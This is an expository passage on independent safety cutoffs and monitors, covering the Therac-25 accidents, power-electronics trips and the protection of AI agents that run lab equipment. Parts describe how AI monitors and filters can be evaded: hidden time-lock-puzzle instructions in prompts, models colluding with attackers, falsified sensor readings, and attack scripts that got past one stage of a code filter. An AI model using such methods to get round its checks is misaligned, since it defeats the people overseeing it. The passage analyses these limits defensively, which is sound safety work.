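A third channel of the same kind would barely help if the shared causes disabled it too. With these numbers, shared failures would be as rare as coincidental ones only if β fell to about 0.1%. IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating β from features such as physical separation and the use of different technologies, and its values for a pair of channels range from 0.5% to 10%. Even at 0.5%, shared failures would be five times as common as coincidental ones. Reducing what the channels share usually helps more than adding another channel.

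The beta factor (β) works best for random faults, such as a component wearing out. Analog Devices' *Designing Power Supplies for Industrial Functional Safety* (2026) distinguishes these from systematic failures, which follow predictably from a cause such as a design or software error. Two channels that run the same program make the same mistake on the same input, so β is close to 1 for software errors. If a learned controller can change the cutoff's limit, no fixed β describes the risk, because the protection depends on what the controller does.

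### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine whose manufacturer replaced much of the usual independent protection with software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records.

The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current because a cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved magnets that spread the electrons into the beam for electron treatment, and the target and filter for X-ray treatment. A third position, used to line up the patient with a lamp, held only a mirror. If the beam came on at X-ray strength without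 the target and filter in place, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had built the Therac-20 with a French company. The two companies based it on an older machine that hospitals had used without a computer, so the computer only added convenience. The Therac-20 kept mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the outset and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. The Therac-25's software positioned the turntable, checked its position, set the beam and controlled whether treatment could start.

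A normal single treatment was about 200 rads. The doses below are estimates because simulations of the faults gave very different results on different machines.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
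| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but much lower than in 1987 | Chronic skin ulcer, later repaired by surgery |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April |

In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then went back and changed it to "e" for electrons. The software took about 8 seconds to set the magnets that bend the beam, and it missed changes made during most of that time. But another routine registered the change and moved the turntable. The machine then fired a beam set for X-rays with the turntable positioned for electrons.

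The 1987 accident at Yakima had a different cause. While waiting for treatment to start, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button on one of those passes, while the turntable was still in the lamp position, and the beam came on at full energy.

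The operators also saw dose readings that were too low, because the concentrated beam saturated the ion chambers that measured the dose. In the first Tyler accident, the console showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested, so the operator pressed the key to proceed and the beam fired again. At Hamilton, the console showed "no dose", and the operator repeated the treatment four times.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error that killed patients treated with the Therac-25 in Tyler, Texas. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week when a new class of students started using it. Leveson and Turner report that the students edited the settings in unusual ways, which sometimes triggered the bug. The machine's separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error only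 blew fuses and tripped breakers. The two machines' programs differed in other ways, but accident records rarely offer such a close comparison of the same fault with and without independent protection.

AECL had several chances to add such protection earlier. After the Hamilton accident, a consultant hired by the clinic recommended a separate sensor for the turntable's position, and the Canadian radiation regulator asked for an independent interlock. AECL instead modified the existing switches and the software, and told hospitals that these changes had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". A physicist at Yakima later cited that figure as one reason the staff had not suspected the machine in December 1985.

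AECL's 1987 corrections included a hardware single-pulse shutdown. Previously, the software stopped the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough for a massive overdose. The new circuit compares each reading from the ion chambers with a fixed threshold and blocks the beam after a single high pulse, without involving the software. Only administrative staff can reset it.

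This circuit has its own logic and limit, but it relies on the same ion chambers. That would probably not have mattered at Tyler. The chambers under-reported the total dose there, but their individual readings were evidently high enough for the software to stop the beam after 0.3 seconds. Relying on the chambers was a bigger problem when the turntable was in the lamp position, because there was no ion chamber in the beam. In the 1987 accident, the console showed no dose, and the machine took 5 or 6 seconds to pause. An AECL manager said that the changes already planned would have prevented the accident, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also required a hardware interlock to stop the beam from starting with the turntable in the wrong position. By then, Halifax had installed its own fixed ion chamber with separate monitoring, and Yakima was getting one.

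AECL also hired an outside consultant to inspect the code. The consultant found no faulty path in the functions that spread the beam and select its energy, but could not be confident in them because the code was too complex. AECL therefore added interlocks for both functions that did not depend on the computer.

Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25*, 30 years after the accidents, that software still often replaced hardware backups in aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants, and often controlled the backups that remained. She was also sceptical of calculated failure probabilities. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about, someone had used such a calculation to argue that the accident could not happen. AECL's 1983 analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

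### AI agents that run equipment

Large language models have begun to operate laboratory equipment, usually by sending commands to existing control software. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), Penkov, Fu and colleagues gave an AI agent control of a magnetron sputtering system, which makes thin films by knocking atoms off a solid target in a vacuum chamber. The agent wrote recipes for a mirror with 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The pairs in its first mirrors were about 20% too thick. The agent corrected the recipe twice using X-ray measurements of the mirrors, which reduced the error to 0.79%.

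The agent sends its requests to the same control application that human operators use. The application checks whether the agent's access key allows each request, then applies its interlocks just before commanding the hardware. The key lets the agent write and run recipes but not command devices directly, and the interface offers no way to bypass the interlocks. The design therefore does well on write access.

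Commands from the operators' panels pass through the same interlocks as the agent's commands, so the laboratory does not need a second set of rules for the agent, and people test the shared rules in everyday use. But the interlocks run inside the application that carries out the agent's recipes, so a crash or a wrong reading could affect both the interlocks and the recipes. The vacuum system is better protected because a separate industrial controller runs it, and the workstation can read its state but not command it.

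The system's configuration file also contained a common-cause fault. It swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves, and the emulator the agent practised on used the same file. Recipes that followed the labels would have released the wrong gas on the real machine, and the safety layer could not have detected this. Penkov and colleagues found the error while preparing instructions for the agent and corrected it before the real runs.

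Another fault left the power supplies' readings out of date while the supplies were delivering 0 V, so the agent could not detect that the plasma was missing. An interlock that depended on those readings would not have detected it either.

Nobody has deliberately tried to break this safety layer. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, but the team acknowledges this gap and does not claim that the layer would withstand a determined attack. The team cites a trapped-ion laboratory that ran 1,932 attack scripts against its own filter for AI-written code and found that one stage could be evaded.

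Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend putting limits on movement, speed and exposure further out of the agent's reach, in the equipment's firmware or the control system wherever possible and otherwise in fixed program code. They draw on their work with agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. They regard an agent as "a fallible operator rather than … a safety controller", and they don't count instructions in its prompt as a safety boundary because the model may misapply them. The facility's existing machine protection should still be able to override the agent.

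They also suggest a gateway, a separate program between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, the gateway lets the agent read a chosen set of signals and write to none of them. Staff then open only the channels a task requires. Changing the agent's code or running a script that opens its own connection does not lift the restriction, because the traffic still has to pass through the gateway.

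For an agent that can write code, removing write access is probably the most important part of independence. The gateway does this well as long as the agent has no other route to the control system and cannot log in to the gateway. Du and colleagues describe a similar weakness in software locks, in which a lock inside the agent's program cannot stop another program from commanding the same instrument.

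However, if a drive fails and keeps its motor moving, neither a gateway nor an action filter can stop the motor, so the equipment still needs a cutoff with its own sensor and actuator.

### Letting the monitor use learned output

Independence can make a monitor overcautious, because a simple monitor has less information than the system it guards. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a monitor can use some of the learned system's output without losing its safety guarantee, though certification standards generally forbid such use.

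Their design belongs to a family called Simplex, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified fallback that takes over when the main controller nears a limit. In an earlier version for cars, a neural network detects obstacles from camera images and lidar (laser distance measurements), while a conventional program searches the lidar data separately. The program provably detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. If it finds a dangerous obstacle that the network missed, a monitor brakes the car. The monitor has no information about lanes, so it may also brake for an obstacle in the next lane.

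Synergistic Simplex gives the monitor the network's estimate of where the lanes are. The monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

The lane detector and the obstacle detector must be independent, which Bansal and colleagues define as neither depending on the other's output, directly or through other functions. They prove that a missed obstacle cannot cause a collision if the lane estimate is correct. The proof also assumes working sensors, stationary obstacles and a speed low enough for the car to stop. Another of their proofs rules out giving the monitor anything that the obstacle detector depends on, because one fault could then affect both.

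The design was tested in simulation by making the network miss an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a monitor and in none with either monitor. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car completed its route in one run out of ten with the earlier monitor and in seven out of ten with the new one. This is a large practical gain, since people are unlikely to keep using a car that stops for no reason.

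The tests assumed correct lane estimates, so they left out the case where independence matters most. The network could miss an obstacle straight ahead and also misplace the lane, so that the obstacle appears to be in the next lane. The earlier monitor would then brake, but the new one might only release the throttle.

Bansal and colleagues calculate this added risk. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error alone causes a failure, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so without a monitor, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the new monitor. When both errors occur, the probability of failure is

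- f₁ with the earlier monitor,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the new monitor,
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no monitor.

If f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, these come to 0.10, 0.51 and 0.91. The team calls the increase in overall risk marginal, but that is true only if the two errors rarely occur together. If each occurs in one situation in 1,000 and 5% of the errors have a shared cause, they coincide about 50 times as often as they would by chance.

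A shared cause is quite plausible in the simulated car, where one neural network produces both the lane and the obstacle estimates from the same cameras and lidar. Neither estimate depends on the other, so they satisfy the definition of independence, but a fault in the layers that feed both could corrupt them together. The fault would then reach the monitor through the lane estimate. This is very close to the situation the team's proof rules out, except that the lane detector adds a step in between.

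Bansal and colleagues respond that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, much like one with faulty brakes. This is partly right, because such a car might drift into oncoming traffic whatever the monitor does. But the new monitor may also let the car hit the obstacle ahead, which the earlier monitor would still have prevented.

The monitor also sends information to the learned system, which does not weaken the monitor. When it rejects a planned action, it passes on the obstacle's position so that the planner can propose another. It checks the new proposal by the same rules and brakes if the proposal is still unsafe. In a separate simulation with a planner that could use this information, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. A monitor could also accept warnings from a neural network without weakening its own limit, if warnings could only make it brake sooner. But this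 would not fix the overcaution, and false warnings would cause more unnecessary stops.

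## Which quantities a cutoff can measure

An overvoltage cutoff can protect a processor because its comparator directly measures the voltage at the processor's pins, and too high a voltage there destroys the processor. Most other harms are harder to measure. No sensor directly measures whether a robot has injured someone, an AI agent has wasted a company's money, or a language model has written something dangerous. An engineer has to choose a related quantity and work out how closely it follows the harm.

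### From beam loss to the meaning of a text

In a particle accelerator, particles that stray from the beam can overheat or melt the parts they hit. Operators mount radiation detectors along the beam pipe to measure the showers of secondary particles that these losses produce. The reading depends on where the particles hit as well as how many hit. Suppose a detector registers five times as much radiation from a loss right beside it as from an equal loss at the spot where it is least sensitive. The limit has to be low enough to catch a harmful loss at that spot, so a loss beside the detector shuts off the beam at a fifth of the harmful level. The cutoff still protects the accelerator, but it also stops some runs that would have done no damage.

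The distance to a person is harder to measure than beam loss. Many mobile robots carry a laser scanner that sweeps a beam around the machine, times the reflections and stops the motors if anything comes too close. The scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, whether that is a person or a cardboard box. Treating every object as a person keeps the cutoff simple but causes some unnecessary stops. A scanner that sweeps a single plane near the floor can also miss someone leaning in from above, and it cannot detect a person behind a pillar until they step out. A neural network that recognised people in camera images might stop the robot less often, but the protection would then depend on a learned component.

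A payment system can count money exactly, but the amount spent can be a poor guide to the harm. If an agent spends $500 on the wrong screws, the company loses about $500, but if it pays a $500 deposit on a $50,000 machine, the company may owe the rest. The system also counts only the payments that go through it, so an agent with access to a second account could exceed the limit.

The meaning of a text is the hardest thing for a sensor to measure. A simple device can count a message's characters or search it for particular words, but whether the message does harm depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next, perhaps weeks later.

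### A gate for AI-written control code

Laboratory equipment is more like the power supply, because many of the ways to damage an instrument involve exceeding a numerical limit. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relied on such limits while an AI agent ran a trapped-ion experiment at Duke University. The apparatus holds a calcium ion and a calcium hydroxide ion in a vacuum with electric fields, and cools and measures them with lasers. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes its own control programs instead of choosing from a fixed set of routines, so nobody can check all the possible programs in advance.

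Every request from the agent goes to a separate program, the safety filter, which runs under its own restricted account. No request reaches the hardware without an authorization token. To issue one automatically, the filter takes four steps:

1. It screens the agent's script for forbidden commands.
2. It runs the script on a separate computer, where software models take the place of the instruments.
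3. It collects from this simulation a list of every operation the real hardware would carry out, including each signal's frequency, amplitude and phase, each output voltage and each switching pulse.
4. It compares every value with the limits that the laboratory's operator has set for that device, and blocks the whole script if any value falls outside them.

The resulting token matches the exact contents of one request and works only once. If the simulation cannot give a definite answer, the filter blocks the request and refers it to a person. A person must also approve requests to instruments the simulation does not cover, and actions that could do irreversible damage.

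Wang and colleagues withheld two especially hazardous devices from the agent. One is an oxygen doser, which lets gas into the vacuum chamber. Its commands appear in the simulation, but the filter rejects any script that contains one. The other is an oven that supplies the atoms for the trap. The oven runs from a separate bench power supply with no connection to the agent, so its protection does not depend on the filter.

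The filter guarantees only that no script drives a device past a limit, provided the operator has declared the device and set the limit. This holds whether the script sets the value directly or builds it up over many passes through a loop. The decision depends entirely on the limits and the simulated operations, and no language model takes part in it. The filter does not check whether an experiment makes sense, so the agent can still run a harmless but pointless one.

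The automatic guarantee covers only scripts that fix all their operations before any measurement comes in. If a script chose its next operation based on a measurement, each yes-or-no result would double the number of possible paths, and 20 such results would give more than a million paths. If a measurement decided when a loop should end, no check of the code could establish in general that the loop ends. The agent's calibration routines did not need to branch on measurements.

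To test how often the filter would block legitimate work, the team ran 631 realistic calibration scripts through it, and all of them passed. If these scripts were a random sample of the laboratory's future work, the false-rejection rate would be below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. However, the team assembled the set itself, so the true rate could be higher. The team plans a long unattended run to gather better evidence. The agent also did useful work with the filter in place. With repeated advice from an operator, it used a magnetic coil to cancel interference from the mains, and extended how long the calcium ion kept its quantum state from about 0.2 to 1.5 milliseconds.

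The safety filter only filters the agent's actions, so the laboratory would still need a separate trip in case an amplifier failed at full power. Wang and colleagues designed it for an agent that makes mistakes, and their adversarial tests showed that it does not fully protect against code written to evade it.

### When someone can falsify the readings

A broken wire or a saturated detector gives a wrong reading by accident, but an attacker who controls a sensor can choose which false reading it gives, and so could a learned controller that can write to the sensor's output. In the single-author preprint *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) works out how many falsified sensors a monitor can tolerate.

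Suppose two voltmeters measure a processor's 1 V supply. An attacker controls one of them, but nobody else knows which. One voltmeter reads 1.0 V and the other reads 1.5 V. There are two possible explanations:

- The supply is at 1.0 V, and the attacker has falsified the higher reading.
- The supply is at 1.5 V, and the attacker has falsified the lower reading.

The monitor receives the same two numbers in both cases, so it must respond the same way however much computing power it has. If it trips, the attacker can shut down a healthy supply at will, and if it does not, the attacker can hide an overvoltage.

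A third voltmeter solves the problem, because the two genuine readings agree and form a majority. If the attacker controls two voltmeters, the monitor needs five, since four readings can split two against two. To tolerate q false readings, the monitor needs 2q + 1 voltmeters.

Most equipment has several quantities that affect one another, and a monitor can often infer one from how the others change. Al-Eryani therefore uses a more general condition, 2q-sparse observability, which holds if the remaining sensors still determine the state of the equipment after any 2q are removed. The number is 2q because an attacker who falsifies half of the readings that distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one leaves the monitor unable to tell which half is genuine.

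The theorem concerns a Simplex monitor that hands over to the fallback controller only after the state leaves a permitted region. When genuine readings are noiseless and the handover is instantaneous, this monitor can guarantee safety against q falsified sensors if and only if the equipment is 2q-sparse observable. The proof that this condition is necessary also assumes that the learned controller can drive the equipment into the unsafe state that the attacker is hiding.

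A more cautious monitor could hand over whenever the readings are consistent with a state outside the permitted region. It would keep the equipment safe even without the condition, but an attacker could trigger the handover at will. When safe and unsafe states can produce identical readings, no monitor can guarantee safety without some unnecessary handovers.

Al-Eryani simulated a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances the load among six cells. Six measurements came from customers' phones and two from counters inside the base stations. The network could tolerate one falsified measurement, so the simulated attacker falsified two. A monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation never intervened, even when the load went far past the overload limit. The cautious monitor handed over control in time and kept the load's deviation from its target to 58% of the limit.

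The attacker's phones cannot write to the counters inside the base stations. With a third counter, the counters alone determined the state, so the monitor could have ignored all six phone readings. This is a strong argument for giving a cutoff a few sensors that the controller cannot reach rather than many that it can. The choice of limit also matters, because the network with two counters could tolerate three falsified measurements when the limit applied to its total load instead of to each cell.

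The theorem builds on established work on reconstructing a system's state from corrupted sensors, so it is probably sound. The figures are less general because they come from a small simulation with linear equations. The attack also requires a very accurate model of the network. When Al-Eryani gave the attacker a model with 1% errors, the false readings became detectable in 92% of trials.

Al-Eryani applies the same reasoning to monitors that read only the messages of AI agents. In another simulation, a monitor scored five agents by how well their reports agreed. The agents accurately reported what they inferred from falsified measurements, so their reports were consistent. No score fell below 0.48, even as the load exceeded its limit. When one agent was simply wrong, its score fell to 0.02. The monitor could detect disagreement, but it could not detect a shared error without an independent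 measurement.

### Filters for text

A text filter decides whether a prompt reaches a language model or whether an answer leaves it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if a common assumption in cryptography is true, there are some models for which no efficient filter can work.

The assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that its sender can seal quickly but nobody else can open without a long calculation. In the classic version, the sender multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n. The solver has to square a starting number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n.

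With the primes 7 and 11, n is 77. Starting from 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. This is the remainder of 2 to the power 1,024, because each squaring doubles the exponent. A sender who knows the primes can divide 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder, 4, and get 2⁴ = 16 at once. This shortcut stays quick even with very large primes and millions of squarings. Everyone else apparently has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help. Nobody has proved that there is no faster way. A large quantum computer would break this version, but cryptographers have built newer puzzles that may resist one.

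Ball and colleagues imagine an attacker who seals a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and hides it in the seemingly random word choices of an ordinary prompt. For the proof, they construct a language model that finds the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction. A filter with much less computing time than the model cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. The filter could stop the attack by rejecting everything, but the theorem requires it to let innocent prompts through. Its designer therefore has to choose between safety and availability, as with the monitor that has two voltmeters.

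Ball and colleagues prove that even filters with much more computing time fail if the model cooperates with the attacker, through either a shared secret key or a public key that the model holds and the attacker can use. These versions of the result need weaker cryptographic assumptions.

They prove a similar result for answers. For any language model, there is a second model and a definition of harm under which the second model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The harm in the proof depends on the solution to a puzzle hidden in the answer, and neither the model nor the filter has direct access to the definition of harm.

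Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network that used a seemingly artificial flaw to steal over $60 million. The warning is reasonable, but their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe is broader than what they prove. The theorems show that some models defeat every efficient filter, but not whether any particular model in use does, or what a filter could do with access to the model's internal workings.

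The theorems do not apply to a voltage limit. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. A duty cycle that would put 2 V on a 1 V processor is easy to recognise as harmful, regardless of how the controller chose it.

Practical filters can still reduce harm. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) found that more filtering lowered the rate of harmful outputs from a range of language models, but that the rate levelled off above zero. They identified harmful outputs largely by keywords, which is an imperfect measure.

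### The undecidability argument

An older argument uses no cryptography and applies to any program that can run other programs. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. They argue that nobody can contain a superintelligent machine in this sense, because no program can predict in every case whether the machine will harm people.

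The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect harm checker existed. For any program T, we could write a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T stops. The harm checker could therefore determine whether any program T stops, which Turing proved impossible, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

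*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that the proof concerns arbitrary programs. Engineers usually need to check one particular program, and they can write it to be easier to check. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program. CSER answers that designers could build the machine not to run arbitrary programs.

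Another possible objection is that real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle try every state. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept this but note that a megabit of memory has about 2 to the power 1,000,000 states, far too many to check. In another single-author preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the impossibility result to the class of all finite hardware configurations.

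A cutoff avoids the problem because it measures a state rather than predicting one. Suppose a converter's processor runs program T and, if T ever finishes, holds the upper switch closed. It may be impossible to work out whether T will finish, but the overvoltage comparator can protect the output without that prediction. If T finishes, the output rises above 1.11 V and the comparator trips.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), by the Cornell computer scientist Fred Schneider, gives a precise theory of this kind of protection. It covers mechanisms that watch a system step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule, including firewalls and most hardware-based protection. Such a mechanism has no information about what the system will do next or might have done instead. Schneider proves that it can enforce a rule only if every violation shows up in the record of what has happened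 so far, after a finite number of steps. "The output never exceeds 1.11 V" meets this requirement. "Every user eventually gets access" does not, because however long someone has waited, access might still come. An engineer can sometimes replace a rule like this with one that meets the requirement, such as "No user waits more than 60 seconds."

The impossibility proof does not apply to the cutoff, because the cutoff gives up some accuracy. Alfonseca and colleagues require their control strategy to allow everything it does not predict to be harmful, whereas an overvoltage trip stops the supply at 1.11 V even if that particular processor would have survived. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate solutions are possible if some errors are accepted. A cutoff can be set so that nearly all of its errors are unnecessary trips. Its designer still has to predict the worst overshoot,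 but the same figure holds for every program.

Melo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for software. They propose an action filter that replaces any output of an AI model that fails a check. This guarantees that every output passes the check, as long as the model always finishes its calculation. An agent that runs a model in a loop might never finish, so they suggest forcing it to stop after a fixed number of steps. A counter can enforce that limit without information about the agent's plans. They acknowledge that the difficulty is defining the check.

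The answer to Alfonseca and colleagues is therefore convincing for voltage but not for text. A supply's output has to pass 1.11 V on its way to 2 V, so a comparator can detect the rise before the processor fails. A harmful message can reach a reader without first passing through any measurable warning state.

### Caps on rate, power and spending

When nobody can measure a harm directly, a limit on something measurable may still contain it. Suppose an AI agent must not leak a confidential file. Whether its messages leak anything depends partly on how they would have differed if the file had been different, so a monitor that watches a single run cannot enforce the rule exactly. Schneider describes a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce: once a program has read a file, it may not send any messages. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file, not interpret the messages.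 This rule prevents leaks through messages sent after the read, but it also blocks all the harmless ones.

A cap on a substitute quantity, or proxy, limits a harm when the harm requires a minimum amount of that quantity. A heater limited to 500 W can deliver at most 30 kilojoules in a minute, whatever its controller does. That is enough to warm a kilogram of water by about 7 °C. If the heater can heat only that water, the power limit also limits the temperature rise. But the same energy could melt a 10-gram piece of steel, so the temperature limit depends on where the heat goes.

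Limits on separate parts may also fail to restrict their combined effect. In the trapped-ion experiment, several channels can drive one laser beam. If each of three channels is allowed to carry 40 milliwatts, a component rated for 100 milliwatts could receive 120 without any channel exceeding its limit. Wang and colleagues leave the operator to write a limit for the combined power.

Spending caps have a similar problem with time. An agent with a limit of $1,000 per calendar day could spend $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after. A limit on the total over any 24 hours prevents this, and a single limit across all the agent's accounts prevents it from splitting a large purchase among them. Neither would catch a contract that commits the company to future payments, so the system would have to count the full commitment when the agent signs, much as brokers check the size of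 an order before it reaches the market. Even then, the cap would not limit the harm the agent could do with what it buys.

Rate limits work well against harm that builds up. If an agent may send at most 100 emails a day, it cannot spam a million people in that time, and a person has more time to notice that something is wrong. But the limit does not stop a single email from disclosing a password. A cap on electricity is even less useful against dangerous text, because a language model uses about as much power to write a harmful paragraph as a harmless one of the same length.

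Several caps can cover more cases than one. Schneider shows that several monitors on the same system enforce all of their rules, so adding a rate limit does not weaken a spending limit. Each added rule can also stop more harmless work, and no combination of caps prevents harm that a single action can do while staying below all of them. For such actions, the operator can set the limit to zero, as Wang and colleagues did with the oxygen doser, or have a person approve each action.

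## How fast a cutoff must act

A cutoff that measures the right quantity can still act too late. The further that quantity overshoots the limit before the cutoff takes effect, the lower an engineer has to set the limit. The size of the overshoot also determines whether the check can run in software.

### The overshoot formula

The general bound was the limit plus the fastest rate of rise times the delay. For the current in a coil, that rate is V / L, where V is the voltage across the coil and L is its inductance. If the switch opens a time t after the current passes the trip level, then

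peak current = trip level + (V / L) × t.

With 400 V across a 200-microhenry coil, the current rises by 2 A every microsecond. If the trip level is 20 A, a hardware trip that takes 3 µs lets the current rise another 6 A, to 26 A. A program that checks the current every 100 µs can detect the crossing almost 100 µs late, and at that rate the current would have risen by almost another 200 A, to about 220 A. The coil's magnetic core would saturate long before then, which would reduce the inductance and make the current rise even faster.

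Basso (2010), *The Over-Power Phenomenon In DCM/CCM-Operated Flyback Converters (Part 1)*, applies the same formula to a 30 W mains adapter. The adapter's control chip limits the current to 2.42 A, but the switch opens 350 nanoseconds late. With 370 V across an inductance of 200 microhenries, the current reaches 3.07 A. The energy in each pulse is proportional to the square of the peak current, so power rises by a larger proportion than current. In a fault, the adapter could deliver about 54 W at this input voltage, compared with 38 W at 120 V.

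The delay runs from when the signal crosses the limit to when the switch opens, and includes the sensor, the comparator, the wiring and the transistor. Electronic Design's *Overpower Compensation for Current-Mode Supplies* (2004) gives an example in which the control chip takes 160 nanoseconds to respond and the transistor takes another 200 because its control terminal has to discharge through a resistor. A faster comparator would remove less than half of that 360-nanosecond total.

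Software can be fast enough for quantities that change slowly. An engineer replying to PCL's *How to disable PWM singal in F28379?*, on a forum for power-electronics software, uses this to separate soft faults from hard ones. If the load suddenly disconnects, the voltage on a large capacitor rises gradually. For example, 10 A flowing into 1,000 microfarads raises it by only 1 V in 100 µs. A current fault may require a shutdown within a few hundred nanoseconds, so it needs a comparator wired to the trip input.

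### Leaving room below the damage level

Because of the overshoot, the trip level must be below the current that causes damage. It must also be well above the normal current, or the converter will keep shutting down needlessly. Thangam and Qi, in *Choosing Appropriate Protection Approach for IGBT and SiC Power Modules*, recommend a trip level at least 1.5 to 2 times the maximum operating current.

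Suppose a converter suffers damage at 40 A and its current can climb by 2 A per microsecond. With the smaller of these margins, the delay determines how much current the converter can use:

| Delay | Overshoot | Highest trip level | Highest operating current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 µs | 0.7 A | 39.3 A | 26 A |
| 3 µs | 6 A | 34 A | 23 A |
| 10 µs | 20 A | 20 A | 13 A |
| 100 µs | 200 A | None | None |

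Increasing the cutoff's response time from 3 µs to 10 µs reduces the usable current by over 40%. At 100 µs, no trip level works, because even a trip at zero current would come too late. The engineer could add a larger coil to slow the current's rise, or use a transistor that withstands more current, but both add cost and usually size.

Measurement error reduces the margin further. If a sensor can read 10% low, a cutoff set to trip at 34 A may not act until the true current is nearly 38 A, and the peak then reaches almost 44 A. To keep the peak below 40 A, the engineer has to set the trip level at about 30.6 A. At that setting, if the sensor reads 10% high, the cutoff trips at a true current of about 28 A.

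Noise also causes false trips. When a transistor turns on, charging its control terminal produces a brief spike in the measured current. This spike can trip the protection, according to Texas Instruments' *Noise on CS Pin Tripping Over Current Protection (OCP)*. A filter can remove the spike, but it adds delay and therefore overshoot.

A limit that varies with the input voltage wastes less of the range. Basso describes a chip that lowers its limit as the input voltage rises, and calculates that the adapter needs a limit of 1.93 A at 370 V to deliver no more than it does at 120 V. With overshoot, the peak is then 2.57 A. But the limit now depends on a second measurement, and if the chip lost that signal, the limit would presumably return to 2.42 A and the peak to 3.07 A.

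The same reasoning applies to a switch to a fallback controller, which has to take over while it can still recover.

### How long a transistor survives a short circuit

In some short circuits, the current bypasses the coil. A typical motor drive has pairs of transistors connected in series across its supply. If both transistors in a pair turn on at once, current flows straight through them, and only the small stray inductance of the wiring slows its rise. Within about a microsecond, only the transistors limit the current, and they heat up very quickly.

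The two main types of high-power transistor differ in how long they survive a short circuit. The older type is the silicon insulated-gate bipolar transistor (IGBT). The newer silicon-carbide MOSFET switches faster and wastes less power. Yu, Jahdi and colleagues write in *Measurements and Review of Failure Mechanisms and Reliability Constraints* that industry expects a power transistor to survive a short circuit for at least 10 µs. Silicon IGBTs do, but commercial silicon-carbide MOSFETs typically last 2 to 7 µs, and less at high temperature or voltage.

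Individual parts can last longer. *Review on Short-Circuit Protection Methods for SiC MOSFETs* (Lyu, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites an IGBT that survived a short circuit for about 33 µs, and an early silicon-carbide part that lasted 12 µs at 25 °C and 600 V but only 7 µs at 200 °C and 750 V. A cutoff has to act fast enough for the hottest transistor at the highest voltage, so survival times measured at room temperature are not much help.

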